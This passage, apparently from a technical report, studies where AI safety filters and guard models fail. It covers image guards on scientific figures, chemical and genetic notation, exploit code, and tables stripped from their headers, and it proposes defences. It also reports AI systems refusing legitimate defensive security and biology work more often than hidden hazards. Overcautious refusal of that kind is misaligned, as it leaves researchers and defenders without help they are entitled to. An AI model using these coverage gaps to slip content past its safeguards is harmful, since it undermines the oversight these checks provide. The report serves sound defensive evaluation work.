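| Repetition | A bracket marked "×2" around the second step | "×2", without the step it applies to |

A text filter for coffee recipes would receive a few numbers and units from this figure, perhaps without the word "coffee". The rest of the paper would often reveal the subject, and a filter that blocks the whole paper also blocks its figures. The filter is more likely to miss the figure when a tool fetches the image file alone, or when the text only refers readers to Figure 2 for the method.

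### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta released its first guard for conversations about images in 2024. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe training an 11-billion-parameter model, which could already read images, to label conversations as safe or unsafe. The guard's 13 hazard categories include violent crimes, hate, sexual content and "indiscriminate weapons", which covers CBRN weapons and powerful explosives.

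Llama Guard 3-11B-vision can classify a user's prompt containing text and an image, or a model's written answer to that prompt. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* warns developers against using it to classify images alone.

For the training data, people wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's models generated harmless and harmful answers. Humans or a larger Llama model then labelled the examples. The final set had 22,500 examples for judging prompts and 40,034 for judging answers. Chi and colleagues chose images to cover every hazard category, but they don't report how many were diagrams.

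Meta's paper and model card give different image sizes for the guard. According to the paper, the software rescales each image into four chunks of 560 × 560 pixels. The model card gives a single size of 224 × 224, which is one twenty-fifth as many pixels in total. If the four chunks form a square, a label 20 pixels high in the larger version would be 4 pixels high in the smaller one, too small to read. A photograph of a knife would be recognisable at either size. Anyone using the guard on diagrams should therefore check what size the software produces.

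Chi and colleagues tested the guard on Meta's internal data:

| What the guard judged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an image | 62.3% | 89.1% | 5.2% | 73.3 |
| Written answer | 91.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 93.8 |

The Llama Guard 3 Vision paper attributes the guard's lower recall on prompts than on responses to ambiguity. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the guard can't always tell which object the user means. The assistant's response usually makes that clear.

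The guard scored highest on answers in the indiscriminate weapons category, which is relevant to CBRN material, with an F1 of 99.5. But a written answer can name a weapon even when the picture reveals nothing, so the score is weak evidence that the guard would recognise a hazardous figure that a model had retrieved but not yet described.

### Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts several images at once. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, Meta cut down a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout, and trained what remained on safety data. Text-only examples outnumbered examples with images by about three to one. Llama Guard 4 keeps the earlier 13 categories and adds a text-only category for abuse of code interpreters.

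According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the software divides an image into tiles of 336 × 336 pixels, then adds a tile showing the whole image at reduced size. A diagram 1,344 pixels wide and 1,008 pixels high would fill 12 tiles. Its small labels might be legible only in those 12 tiles, while the extra tile shows how the parts fit together, so the guard has to combine the two. Meta also advises developers to give the guard images at the same resolution and proportions as the main model receives, which avoids the mismatch in detail that can arise with scanned pages.

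Like its predecessor, Llama Guard 4 classifies an image together with the text of a prompt, and Meta says that it is "not designed to perform image-only classification". Its standard template has places for a user's messages and a model's messages but none for a retrieved document, so a developer would have to present a retrieved figure as though the user had sent it, along with the user's question or the figure's caption. If the question is "Can you explain this method?", the guard would have to detect the hazard in the picture. The text guard that Nawal and colleagues tested relied heavily on the request in such cases, and an image guard might too.

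Meta's own results for Llama Guard 4 cover its classification of model answers. Recall was 41% on what appears to be the test with one image per prompt, compared with 69% on English text. On the image test, the false positive rate was 9% and F1 was 38. These figures are equally weighted averages over 13 categories, including defamation and elections, which can require up-to-date facts, so recall on weapons could be considerably better or worse.

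In the same results, Llama Guard 4's recall was 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, which implies that the older guard caught about 31% of harmful answers. In the 2024 paper, it caught 91.6%. Both figures come from Meta's internal tests, so the choice of examples can apparently change measured recall by a factor of three. Neither figure reliably indicates how well the guard would handle scientific diagrams.

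### Tests outside Meta

Independent comparisons have also found low scores. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on five sets of image prompts in *GuardReasoner-Omni* and found an average F1 of 38.76. However, three of the five sets contained only images, and the guard isn't designed to judge images alone.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of image guards in *SafeAtlas-VL*. Their results show how much each guard depends on the accompanying text. The table gives F1 scores. The first column of scores is an average over five outside tests of images or prompts with images, and the others come from the team's own test set, SafeAtlas-Bench.

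| Guard model | Five outside tests | Image alone | Image with a request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 25.2 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.3 | 25.9 | 61.1 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 68.2 | 27.2 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion parameters | 78.0 | 63.9 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion parameters | 80.6 | 73.5 | 95.4 | 93.2 |

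All five models did worst on SafeAtlas-Bench when they had only the image. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0, meaning it caught essentially none of the harmful images. NVIDIA's much newer Nemotron guard scored only slightly higher than Llama Guard 4 on images alone, though it did far better when it also had a request.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. SafeAtlas Guard has an advantage on SafeAtlas-Bench because Wang and colleagues built its training data the same way they built the benchmark. Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL were two of the three models that labelled the requests and answers, so their scores on those may be too high. Llama Guard 4 may be at a disadvantage on the image collection, which includes AI-generated pictures that Meta says the model doesn't support.

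Even so, the scores for images alone matter for retrieval, because a figure from a journal arrives without a hostile request. A guard that relies on such a request to detect a hazard will miss cases that a guard trained to classify images alone might catch.

### How image guards learn

A better score on these tests still wouldn't show that a guard can recognise a hazardous diagram. Image guards learn mainly from photographs and generated scenes, and the training set for SafeAtlas Guard shows how this happens. Wang and colleagues built it in four main steps:

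1. They gathered 211 million web images from sources such as news sites, social media, streaming services and search engines. They also generated 27 million images from written descriptions of mostly risky scenes.
2. Software discarded duplicates and images that were blurred, too dark or too bright.
3. Language models wrote more than 8,480 short phrases and scene descriptions covering 55 types of harm. A model called CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, kept only the images that matched one closely enough.
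4. Two general-purpose models labelled each remaining image, and the team discarded it if they disagreed.

This produced about 747,000 different images, which the team combined with requests and answers to make 1.5 million training examples. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample of 4,500 items to be correct, so the method seems to work well for the harms it targets.

Suppose a developer used the same steps to build a filter for coffee recipes. The scene descriptions might include "a barista pours milk into a cup" and "a bag of roasted beans on a café table". Photographs would match these closely, but the brewing diagram, with its outlines and arrows, probably wouldn't. The software might also discard the diagram as too bright, because most of it is white paper. If two diagrams differed only in water temperature, the software might treat them as duplicates and keep just one. And if only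 one of the two labelling models recognised the brewing method, the software would remove the diagram because the models disagreed.

Each of these steps favours images whose subject is obvious at a glance. None is designed to exclude diagrams, though, and a collection this large probably contains some.

Other guards seem to have a similar emphasis. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to treat naming a person in a photograph as a possible privacy violation, a risk that rarely applies to flow charts. Google tested its image guard, ShieldGemma 2, on an internal set of about 500 synthetic examples for each harm policy, such as sexual content or dangerous content, according to the *ShieldGemma model card*.

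Photographs of violence, sex and weapons usually show visible signs of the hazard, such as blood, bare skin or a gun. A guard model can learn to associate those shapes and textures with the "unsafe" label. In a technical diagram, the hazard may depend on a chemical name, a quantity or the direction of an arrow. A diagram for brewing coffee and one for brewing tea could show the same kettle, filter and jug and differ by only one word. To tell them apart, the guard has to read that word and interpret it correctly.

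Adding hazardous diagrams to the training data could cause a different problem if nearly all the diagrams there were labeled "unsafe". The guard might then learn to flag every drawing with boxes and arrows, as HaloGuard's early version did with non-Latin scripts, and chemistry teachers and engineers would get most of the false alarms. Balanced pairs like HaloGuard's, made of drawings as similar as the coffee and tea diagrams, could help prevent this.

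Guards may do better than their training images suggest, because they get their reading ability from general vision-language models, many of which can read labels and follow arrows. Safety training may also carry over to new kinds of pictures. SafeAtlas Guard had no text-only examples in its training data, yet it averaged an F1 of 83.7 on four text-only tests, slightly above the best specialised text guard in the comparison. However, many of its training examples paired images with written requests and answers, so the language of those tests was familiar. Technical diagrams could differ much more from what a guard saw in training.

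### The Virology Capabilities Test

Whether a weak image guard leaves a coverage gap depends on how well models can use scientific images. The best evidence from a hazardous field comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to measure practical knowledge of virology lab work, especially troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio included methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but left out overtly hazardous material, so the test is itself a form of proxy content.

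Virologists with doctorates or in doctoral training wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each question gives a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements. To get credit, the person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

| Who answered | Score |
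|---|---|
| 36 virology experts, average | 22.1% |
| Expert at the 78th percentile | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, OpenAI's test | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, SecureBio's test | 57.8% |

GPT-5.5 already outscored every expert who had taken the test, though experts often answer only some of the questions in SecureBio's evaluations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the same result for the next model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% was the highest score SecureBio had seen. That score excludes questions the model refused to answer, which partly explains why it is higher than OpenAI's own. SecureBio ran its test with OpenAI's safety classifiers turned off, so the score measures the model's abilities rather than what the finished product would allow.

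These scores combine questions with and without images, so a model could do well mainly on the text questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the text questions from a 279-question version of the test, excluding the 172 (62%) that require images. If the 322-question version has the same mix, GPT-6 Astra must have answered at least about 28% of the image questions correctly to reach 55.8%, even if it got every text question right. That is above the experts' average on the whole test, and the true figure is probably higher, since a perfect score on the text questions is unlikely.

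Models read some kinds of scientific figures better than others, so a model that can interpret one kind of laboratory image may still misread a crowded chart or a molecular structure. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, cites earlier research that found systematic failures on chemistry and materials questions that required reading a figure. The coverage gap would be smaller for figures that models misread.

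### An unmeasured gap

GPT-6 Astra's 55.8% is its accuracy on difficult virology questions, while Llama Guard 4's 38.76 is an F1 score on images of everyday harms. The difference between them therefore doesn't show the size of the gap, and neither score measures how often a guard recognises a hazardous scientific figure.

A search of research preprints found no guard model from 2025 or 2026 with published results on scientific figures, so the size of this gap remains unknown. The search may have missed such a test, and developers may have run their own without publishing the results.

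The gap could be smaller than the low image scores suggest. Many figures contain readable labels, and a guard that understood them might not need to interpret much of the drawing. Most figures also come with a caption and several pages of text that could trigger a filter on their own. But the gap could be larger, because most of the published tests show harms that an untrained person would recognise, while a dangerous diagram may look ordinary to anyone outside the field.

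In the meantime, a developer could give the guard the figure together with its caption and the nearby text, which suits the way Llama Guard works better than sending the image alone. For documents on sensitive subjects, a larger vision-language model could examine the figures or describe them in words for a text filter. A topic classifier that reads the paper's text could choose which documents get this extra check, so that harmless ones with many diagrams, such as cookbooks, skip it. This would still miss figures that arrive without text, unless the system sent all of them to the larger model.

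## SciSafeEval: molecules and genetic sequences written in notation

Scientists often write molecules and genes as strings of letters, digits and symbols. These strings are ordinary text, so software can usually extract them from a web page without error and pass them to a filter. But a filter trained on prose may not recognise what they describe. SciSafeEval, a 2024 safety benchmark, included such strings because earlier tests focused on prose.

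### Caffeine in five notations

| Notation | Caffeine |
|---|---|
| Systematic name | 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione |
| Molecular formula | C8H10N4O2 |
| SMILES | `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C` |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C8H10N4O2/c1-10-4-9-6-5(10)7(13)12(3)8(14)11(6)2/h4H,1-3H3` |
| CAS registry number | 58-08-2 |

SMILES notation writes out a molecule atom by atom along a path through it, as Runcie, Imrie and Deane explain in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026). In caffeine's string, C, N and O are carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and "=" is a double bond. Parentheses enclose side branches, and matching digits mark two atoms that bond to close a ring. InChI divides the same information into layers, beginning with the formula. A CAS number identifies an entry in a chemical registry and contains no information about the molecule's structure.

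Only the systematic name contains anything like a word. A classifier that learned to recognise papers on decaffeination from "coffee", "caffeine" and "beans" would find none of those words in the table, and a keyword list would have the same problem.

Biologists write DNA with the letters A, C, G and T, and proteins with one letter for each amino acid. The DNA string TGTGCTAAAGAA encodes four amino acids, written C, A, K and E. A keyword filter for cake recipes could therefore flag this protein sequence by mistake, and could miss sugar when it is written in SMILES, a text notation for molecules.

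### One molecule, many strings

A SMILES path can start at any atom and take the branches in any order, so most molecules have many valid strings. All three of these are caffeine:

- `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`
- `O=C1C2=C(N=CN2C)N(C)C(=O)N1C`
- `Cn1cnc2c1c(=O)n(C)c(=O)n2C`

The lower-case letters in the last one mark atoms in aromatic rings, which share some of their electrons around the ring.

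A program can turn any of them into a canonical form by ranking the atoms with fixed rules and always taking the same path. RDKit, a free chemistry program, converts all three to `Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O`. Other programs follow different rules and may produce a different canonical string, so a filter has to use the same program for its reference list and the documents it checks.

Language models' performance also depends on which string represents a molecule. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models on nine notations, with tasks that included matching a molecule to a plain-English description. Canonical SMILES was among the best notations for 13 of the models, while SMILES with the atoms in random order was among the best for seven.

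### How tokenisation breaks up notation

Tokenisers break up chemical notation, as they do Swahili words, because it is rare in most of the text they are trained on. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) shows that a string that begins much like caffeine's can be split into single characters, pairs such as "CN" and "C=", or larger fragments such as "CN1". A general tokeniser may mix all of these and split the string at points that have no chemical meaning.

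For example, the acid group in vinegar is `C(=O)O`. In *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), the tokeniser of the general-purpose model Llama 3 split this group into five tokens, one of which joined an opening bracket to a bond symbol. The team added 17,795 tokens to the vocabulary, most of them common pieces of SMILES strings, and the group became a single token. The median length of a SMILES string fell from 41 tokens to 10.

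Kalamkar and colleagues then trained two copies of the model on the same chemistry text, one with the new vocabulary and one without. When they asked for the SMILES string that matched a systematic name, the copy with the old vocabulary got 139 of 2,993 exactly right, and the copy with the new one got 1,695. But the copy with the new vocabulary did worse at converting SMILES to a molecular formula, with 77 correct answers compared with 357 for the other copy.

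Splitting strings correctly can also depend on context. In SMILES, "Sc" means a sulphur atom bonded to a carbon atom, but "[Sc]" means the metal scandium. According to *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (2024), this ambiguity occurs more than half a million times in PubChem, a large public database of molecules.

Genetic sequences have no spaces or punctuation to suggest where a meaningful unit begins. Tokenisers often merge several capital letters into one token, which hides the individual letters from the model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that adding line breaks to sequences more than tripled models' accuracy at aligning them. A filter could also add line breaks before passing a sequence to a classifier.

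### What SciSafeEval tested

In *SciSafeEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how safely language models handle scientific tasks in what they call four languages: ordinary text, molecules, proteins and genomes. The benchmark has about 32,000 items in 11 tasks across chemistry, biology, medicine and physics. A harmless item in the same style might give a model caffeine's SMILES string and ask what the molecule does.

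SciSafeEval tested models with no worked examples, with a few, and with instructions to reason step by step, since any of these might change how a model responds to a hazardous request. It also included an optional jailbreak setting.

This range made the benchmark a useful early test, but Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeSci* that many of the benchmark's tasks carry relatively little hazard, such as looking up basic facts or sorting items into classes. They also object to the use of another language model to judge the answers. A judge that reads notation poorly could mistake a harmful string for a harmless one, which would make the model under test appear safer than it was.

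Zhu and colleagues built a larger benchmark, with more than 250,000 items and 125 tasks. It includes SMILES, protein and DNA strings, and every question has a fixed answer that software can check. They tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On questions about safety knowledge, such as whether a compound is flammable, accuracy ranged from 32% to 80%. On requests that a model should decline, the share of safe responses ranged from 16% to 65%.

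Those averages combine prose with notation, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from notation. *SafeMol* (2026) could separate the two, because it tests models that accept molecular structures with text alone and again with the structure added. It counts both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. But all three benchmarks test how a model answers a request, not whether a guard model would flag a retrieved document full of notation.

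### How well current models read notation

Runcie and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 9,201 molecules added to PubChem after the model's release, so the model was less likely to have memorised them. GPT-5 had no tools and used a low level of reasoning.

| Task for GPT-5 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Turn SMILES into an explicit list of atoms and bonds | 92.3% |
| Turn a systematic name into the same kind of list | 71.0% |
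| Turn a systematic name into SMILES | 43.7% |
| Turn SMILES into a systematic name | 43.5% |

GPT-5 could usually work out a molecule's structure from SMILES but often failed to write that structure in another standard notation. Its successors do better, and a browsing agent that can run code can leave the conversion to a program such as RDKit.

Small models, which developers often use as guards, are much worse at this notation before they are trained on it. *MolLangData* (2026) tested whether models could write the SMILES string for a molecule described in words. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, got 12.5% exactly right, and only 27.3% of its answers were valid SMILES. After training on the task, it beat all but two of 16 much larger models. Writing SMILES is harder than reading it, so the low starting score may exaggerate how badly a guard of that size would read notation.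 Still, the improvement suggests that a small model's weakness with SMILES comes more from its training than from its size.

However, training on one notation may not carry over to another. Raja and colleagues compared two chemistry models with the general model they were built on. At matching molecules in SMILES to descriptions, the general model was 27% accurate and the chemistry models were 72% and 80% accurate. But both chemistry models scored close to zero at writing molecules in InChI. A guard trained only on SMILES could similarly fail to recognize hazardous molecules written in other notations.

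### Words and molecules in biosecurity tests

Recognising a molecule is easier than judging whether a document about it is dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle that judgement in biology. The team wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research, including one that resembled work on snake antivenom, and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard that became clear only after analysis of the attached data. They ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it.

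Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate research more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model could reason about the task.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on its biology. They cite a correlation of 0.91 across combinations between refusal rates on the two sets of tasks, but that alone is weak evidence, because a strict system would refuse more of everything, whatever it was reacting to. The higher refusal rate on harmless tasks is more convincing. However, the harmless tasks used a lot of alarming vocabulary and the hazardous ones avoided it, so the rates probably exaggerate how often the same systems make these mistakes in ordinary use.

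The team also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, without carrying it out. Some models then identified 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small, and it was measured on few tasks because filters blocked so many.

A model with specialised knowledge doesn't necessarily judge hazards better. In tests by Raja and colleagues, a model built for chemistry mistook an antifungal drug for a chemical weapon and refused to continue.

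### Translating notation before classifying it

A classifier doesn't have to read notation if software translates it first. For a paper that contains caffeine's SMILES string, a filter could work in four steps:

1. Detect that the string is notation.
2. Convert it to a standard form, such as RDKit's canonical SMILES.
3. Look up that form in a database and attach a plain label, such as "caffeine, a stimulant found in coffee".
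4. Classify the labelled string together with the text around it.

Some notations are easy to detect. Every standard InChI string starts with "InChI=", and a CAS number ends in a check digit. To verify caffeine's number, 58-08-2, a program multiplies the digits before the last one, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and 4, then adds the results. The sum is 8 + 0 + 24 + 20 = 52, which ends in 2, the same as the check digit. About one in ten random numbers in this format would also pass.

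DNA and protein strings stand out as long runs of letters from a small alphabet. SMILES is harder to detect because short strings can look like ordinary text. For example, the "CC" at the top of an email is also the SMILES string for ethane. A filter could require a minimum length and then use RDKit to check whether the string describes a possible molecule. Kalamkar and colleagues used RDKit to discard invalid strings from their chemistry data.

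Chemistry software should convert the SMILES strings to names, since even GPT-5 correctly named fewer than half of those it was given. A wrong name could be worse than none, because the classifier would get a plausible name for a different molecule.

The label helps because models handle plain names well. Raja and colleagues compared nine notations in 16 models, and systematic names were the best in every model for matching molecules to descriptions. *Lost in Tokenization* (2025) reports a similar result in biology, where models drew better conclusions when given a description of a protein's context than when given only the raw sequence.

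Some molecules won't be in any database, but the filter can still label them by family. Caffeine, for example, is a methylxanthine, and so is theobromine, a compound in chocolate that has one fewer methyl group. A protein sequence might be labeled "resembles a milk protein". The family is only a hint, because a small change in structure can make a molecule much more or less harmful.

*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues) describes a related system that checks AI-designed molecules. It analyses each molecule's structure and retrieves similar molecules from a collection of safety knowledge. A language model then predicts and explains the possible risks. A retrieval filter could use most of this method, but it would also have to assess the whole document.

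### Why a name doesn't settle the hazard

Most papers that name a dangerous agent are about diagnosis, treatment or protection. The simplest filter of this kind would block many of them, because it would block every document that names a molecule or microbe on a list.

Suppose a company wants to block instructions for decaffeination, and 1,000 retrieved papers mention caffeine. Only 20 explain how to remove it, while the others are about sleep, headaches or sport. A filter that blocks all 1,000 has 100% recall and 2% precision. A classifier that also reads the surrounding text might catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, or 49 papers. Its precision would be about 27%, and it would let through 931 harmless papers that the first filter blocks.

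Zhu and colleagues also argue that the hazard of a scientific question depends on its context. To decide which questions a model should answer, they assumed it shouldn't refuse anything a person could find on a public website. That rule is convenient for sorting test questions, but a retrieval filter that followed it would block almost nothing, because nearly everything a browsing model fetches is already public. The filter needs a policy based on what the document would help someone do.

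A tool sometimes fetches a bare database entry, with no surrounding text to judge. The missing context usually matters less for a molecule than for a genetic sequence. Caffeine's SMILES string shows how its atoms connect but not how to make it or extract it from a coffee bean. A genetic sequence is closer to usable because companies make DNA to order, although screening those orders is a separate safeguard. A filter could therefore let most bare molecular structures through and send sequences from families of concern, along with the user's request and the source page's title, to a more careful check.

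## Exploit code, tables and supplementary data files

A filter can receive the full text of program code or a table without recognising what it describes, as with chemical notation. With supplementary files published alongside a paper, the filter may never receive the contents.

### Code with few descriptive words

Suppose a bakery runs an automatic mixer and oven with this program:

```
add(1, 200)
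add(2, 200)
mix(90)
heat(180, 25)
```

If a machine's hopper 1 holds flour and its hopper 2 holds sugar, the commands that dispense from them can be part of a cake recipe without containing any word for food. A filter trained on written recipes would have almost nothing to recognise. A model that had both the commands and the machine's manual could work out the recipe from what each command does.

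Most published code is easier to identify because programmers add comments and a page of explanation, which are often enough for a topic classifier to escalate it. The second stage then has to judge what the code is for, which may not be clear from its behaviour. A program that backs up family photos reads files, encrypts them and sends them to another computer, and a program that steals photos may do the same without the owner's consent.

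Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, built this overlap into a test of 100 programs. The 50 harmless ones included encryption and networking tools, so a model couldn't treat either feature as proof of malice. All the programs were compiled into machine instructions, which software called a decompiler had to turn back into approximate source code. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 score was 71.8 with one decompiler, 61.1 with another and 79.5 with both. Most of the errors in the study were missed malicious programs. A filter for retrieved programs would need the same conversion step, and mistakes there would carry over to the classifier, as they do with OCR.

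### How well classifiers recognise malicious code

*SkillGate* (2026) tested a classifier that looks for malicious "skills", which are files of instructions and code that people add to a coding agent. The classifier wrongly flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files, while two pattern-matching scanners wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4%. A version of one scanner that used a language model had a false positive rate of 0.73%, but at that setting it caught only 18.0% of the malicious files.

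Even at a rate of 1.13%, false alarms can make up a large share of flagged files when malicious files are rare. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* that the main public library of Python software has 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, about 45% of the files SkillGate flagged would be harmless, even if it caught every malicious one.

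Ryan and colleagues also tested 13 language models on files from that library. Average F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, and the models often flagged safe packages. Only 10 of the 103 files were malicious, so each miss would lower recall by ten percentage points. In a second task, the models recognised malicious behaviour that followed familiar code patterns but missed behaviour that depended on the wider context or the author's intent.

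A good malware detector isn't necessarily a good hazard filter. These studies test whether a detector can recognize programs that would harm the person who runs them, while a hazard filter has to identify files that would help a reader attack someone else. A tool for testing a company's own network, for example, may be safe to install and still be useful to an intruder. False alarms may also be more common on security tools than on ordinary software. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that its detector can mistake harmless system-administration and automated-testing code for malicious code.

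### Why defenders and attackers need the same file

*CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of 430 security tasks into three phases: explaining a software flaw, producing a proof of concept, and producing an exploit. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as unauthorised access.

Software maintainers often need a proof of concept to confirm a flaw and check that their repair works, but an attacker could start from the same file. Security teams also study working exploits and malware to learn how to detect them. A filter can't rely on a file's label, because public code collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

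Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, point out that existing tests mix requests for ready-to-run software with requests for security knowledge that a person would still have to put into practice. They sorted prompts into 4,748 requests for software and 1,923 for knowledge. A developer testing a retrieval filter could sort documents the same way, since a filter might catch most articles about attacks but miss much of the code itself.

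Models already refuse some requests from defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3% of malware-analysis requests and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure.

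### Cyber classifiers and vetted access

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking divides cybersecurity content into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Low-risk dual use includes education that could plausibly support an attack, while harmful actions include working malware and password theft. A two-stage monitor like ChatGPT agent's assigns the category, and OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will probably flag some valuable work.

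The later system card for GPT-5.6 gives the recall of the combined system, which OpenAI tested on difficult examples that experts had checked:

| What the system checked | Recall, biology | Recall, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The examples differ between subjects, so the lower cybersecurity figures don't prove that the monitor is worse at cybersecurity in everyday use. The results also don't include a false positive rate, the share of legitimate work that the monitor blocked.

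Anthropic also uses two stages. According to the trade publication SC Media, the first examines the model's internal activations and the second is a classifier that makes the final decision. Anthropic sets a "safety margin" as well, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks to be more confident of catching harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

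Because the same file can help attackers or defenders, both companies also check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the new programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without the system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research.

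On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The model's own training therefore accounted for nearly all the refusals on this test, and removing the outside filter made little difference. The filter may matter more for routine defensive work, which the test didn't cover.

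Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users |

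Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

Vetting users lets a filter treat the same file differently for different people. But a product can reserve exploit code for approved users only if its classifier identifies it as exploit code.

### Table rows without their headers

A table separates its values from the words that explain them. Here is one row from a bakery's records, with and without its header:

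| Version | What the filter receives |
|---|---|
| Row alone | B7, 200, 200, 200, 4, 180, 25 |
| Row with header | Batch: B7, flour (g): 200, sugar (g): 200, butter (g): 200, eggs: 4, oven (°C): 180, minutes: 25 |

The first version could come from almost any spreadsheet. The second is most of a sponge recipe.

When a filter splits a long document, it often separates a table's rows from their header. HaloGuard, for example, reads 1,200 tokens at a time, which is 60 rows if each row takes 20 tokens. A table of 6,000 rows would then fill 100 chunks, and only the first would contain the header.

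Layout also affects what models understand when they do receive the whole table. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) tested three models on made-up tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from wide to tall. The models received a value from one named column and had to find the value in another column of the same row. They received each table both row by row and column by column, with the heading beside the values in the column version. Which layout worked better depended on the table's shape. The proposed explanation is that models do best when the values and labels they need are close together.

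Two other studies support this. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) suggests that JSON, a format that repeats the column name beside every value, helps models understand each row by itself. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats across five models and found that models had difficulty when tables had merged cells or several levels of headers. The format had a modest effect on average, with LaTeX, a typesetting format common in science, scoring 0.777 and another format scoring 0.812.

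All three studies measured question answering, so they don't show how often a hazard filter would miss a table. The browsing model may also struggle with a badly arranged table, which would narrow the gap between it and the filter. But if the model can run code, it can open the original spreadsheet and look up each value under its header, while the filter may have only a stream of numbers.

### What scientific archives keep in supplementary files

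Much of the data behind a paper is stored outside it. Wei, Leaman and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency*, examined the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, and found that 40% of the articles published in 2023 had at least one supplementary file.

| File type | Share of files | Share of text and table data, by size |
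|---|---|---|
| PDF, Word and PowerPoint | 53.7% | 2.7% |
| Excel | 13.9% | 66.3% |
| Plain text, including simple tables | 6.2% | 31.0% |
| Images, audio and video | 7.9% | Not included |
| Compressed archives | 6.1% | Not included |
| Other, such as statistics-software files | 12.3% | Not included |

In a sample of 10,000 articles, the supplementary tables took up 142 times as much space as the tables in the articles. Most of the supplementary table data was ordinary research data, and measurements of gene and protein activity made up nearly 60% of the total.

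Software can read most of these files. Wei and colleagues converted 99.46% of 5.1 million text-bearing files, including more than 800,000 from inside compressed archives. But when they checked the files from 100 articles by hand, 65% of the tables still had their rows and columns. All the others came from PDFs, which hold only about 2% of the supplementary table data.

A filter designed for prose may get little information from a file even when it can read the text. *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files* counted accession numbers, the codes that identify entries in scientific databases, and found about 8.1 million in the supplementary files of articles from 2023. Of these, 87% were in Excel files. A filter would have to look up each code to determine which gene or protein it refers to.

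Wei and colleagues note that PubMed and PubMed Central don't index the contents of supplementary files, so a search finds the article and someone has to open its attachments separately. Some retrieval tools never open them, and others return an error or cut the file short. If an agent downloads an attachment and opens it with code, but the filter checks only the article, the filter misses any hazardous content in the attachment.

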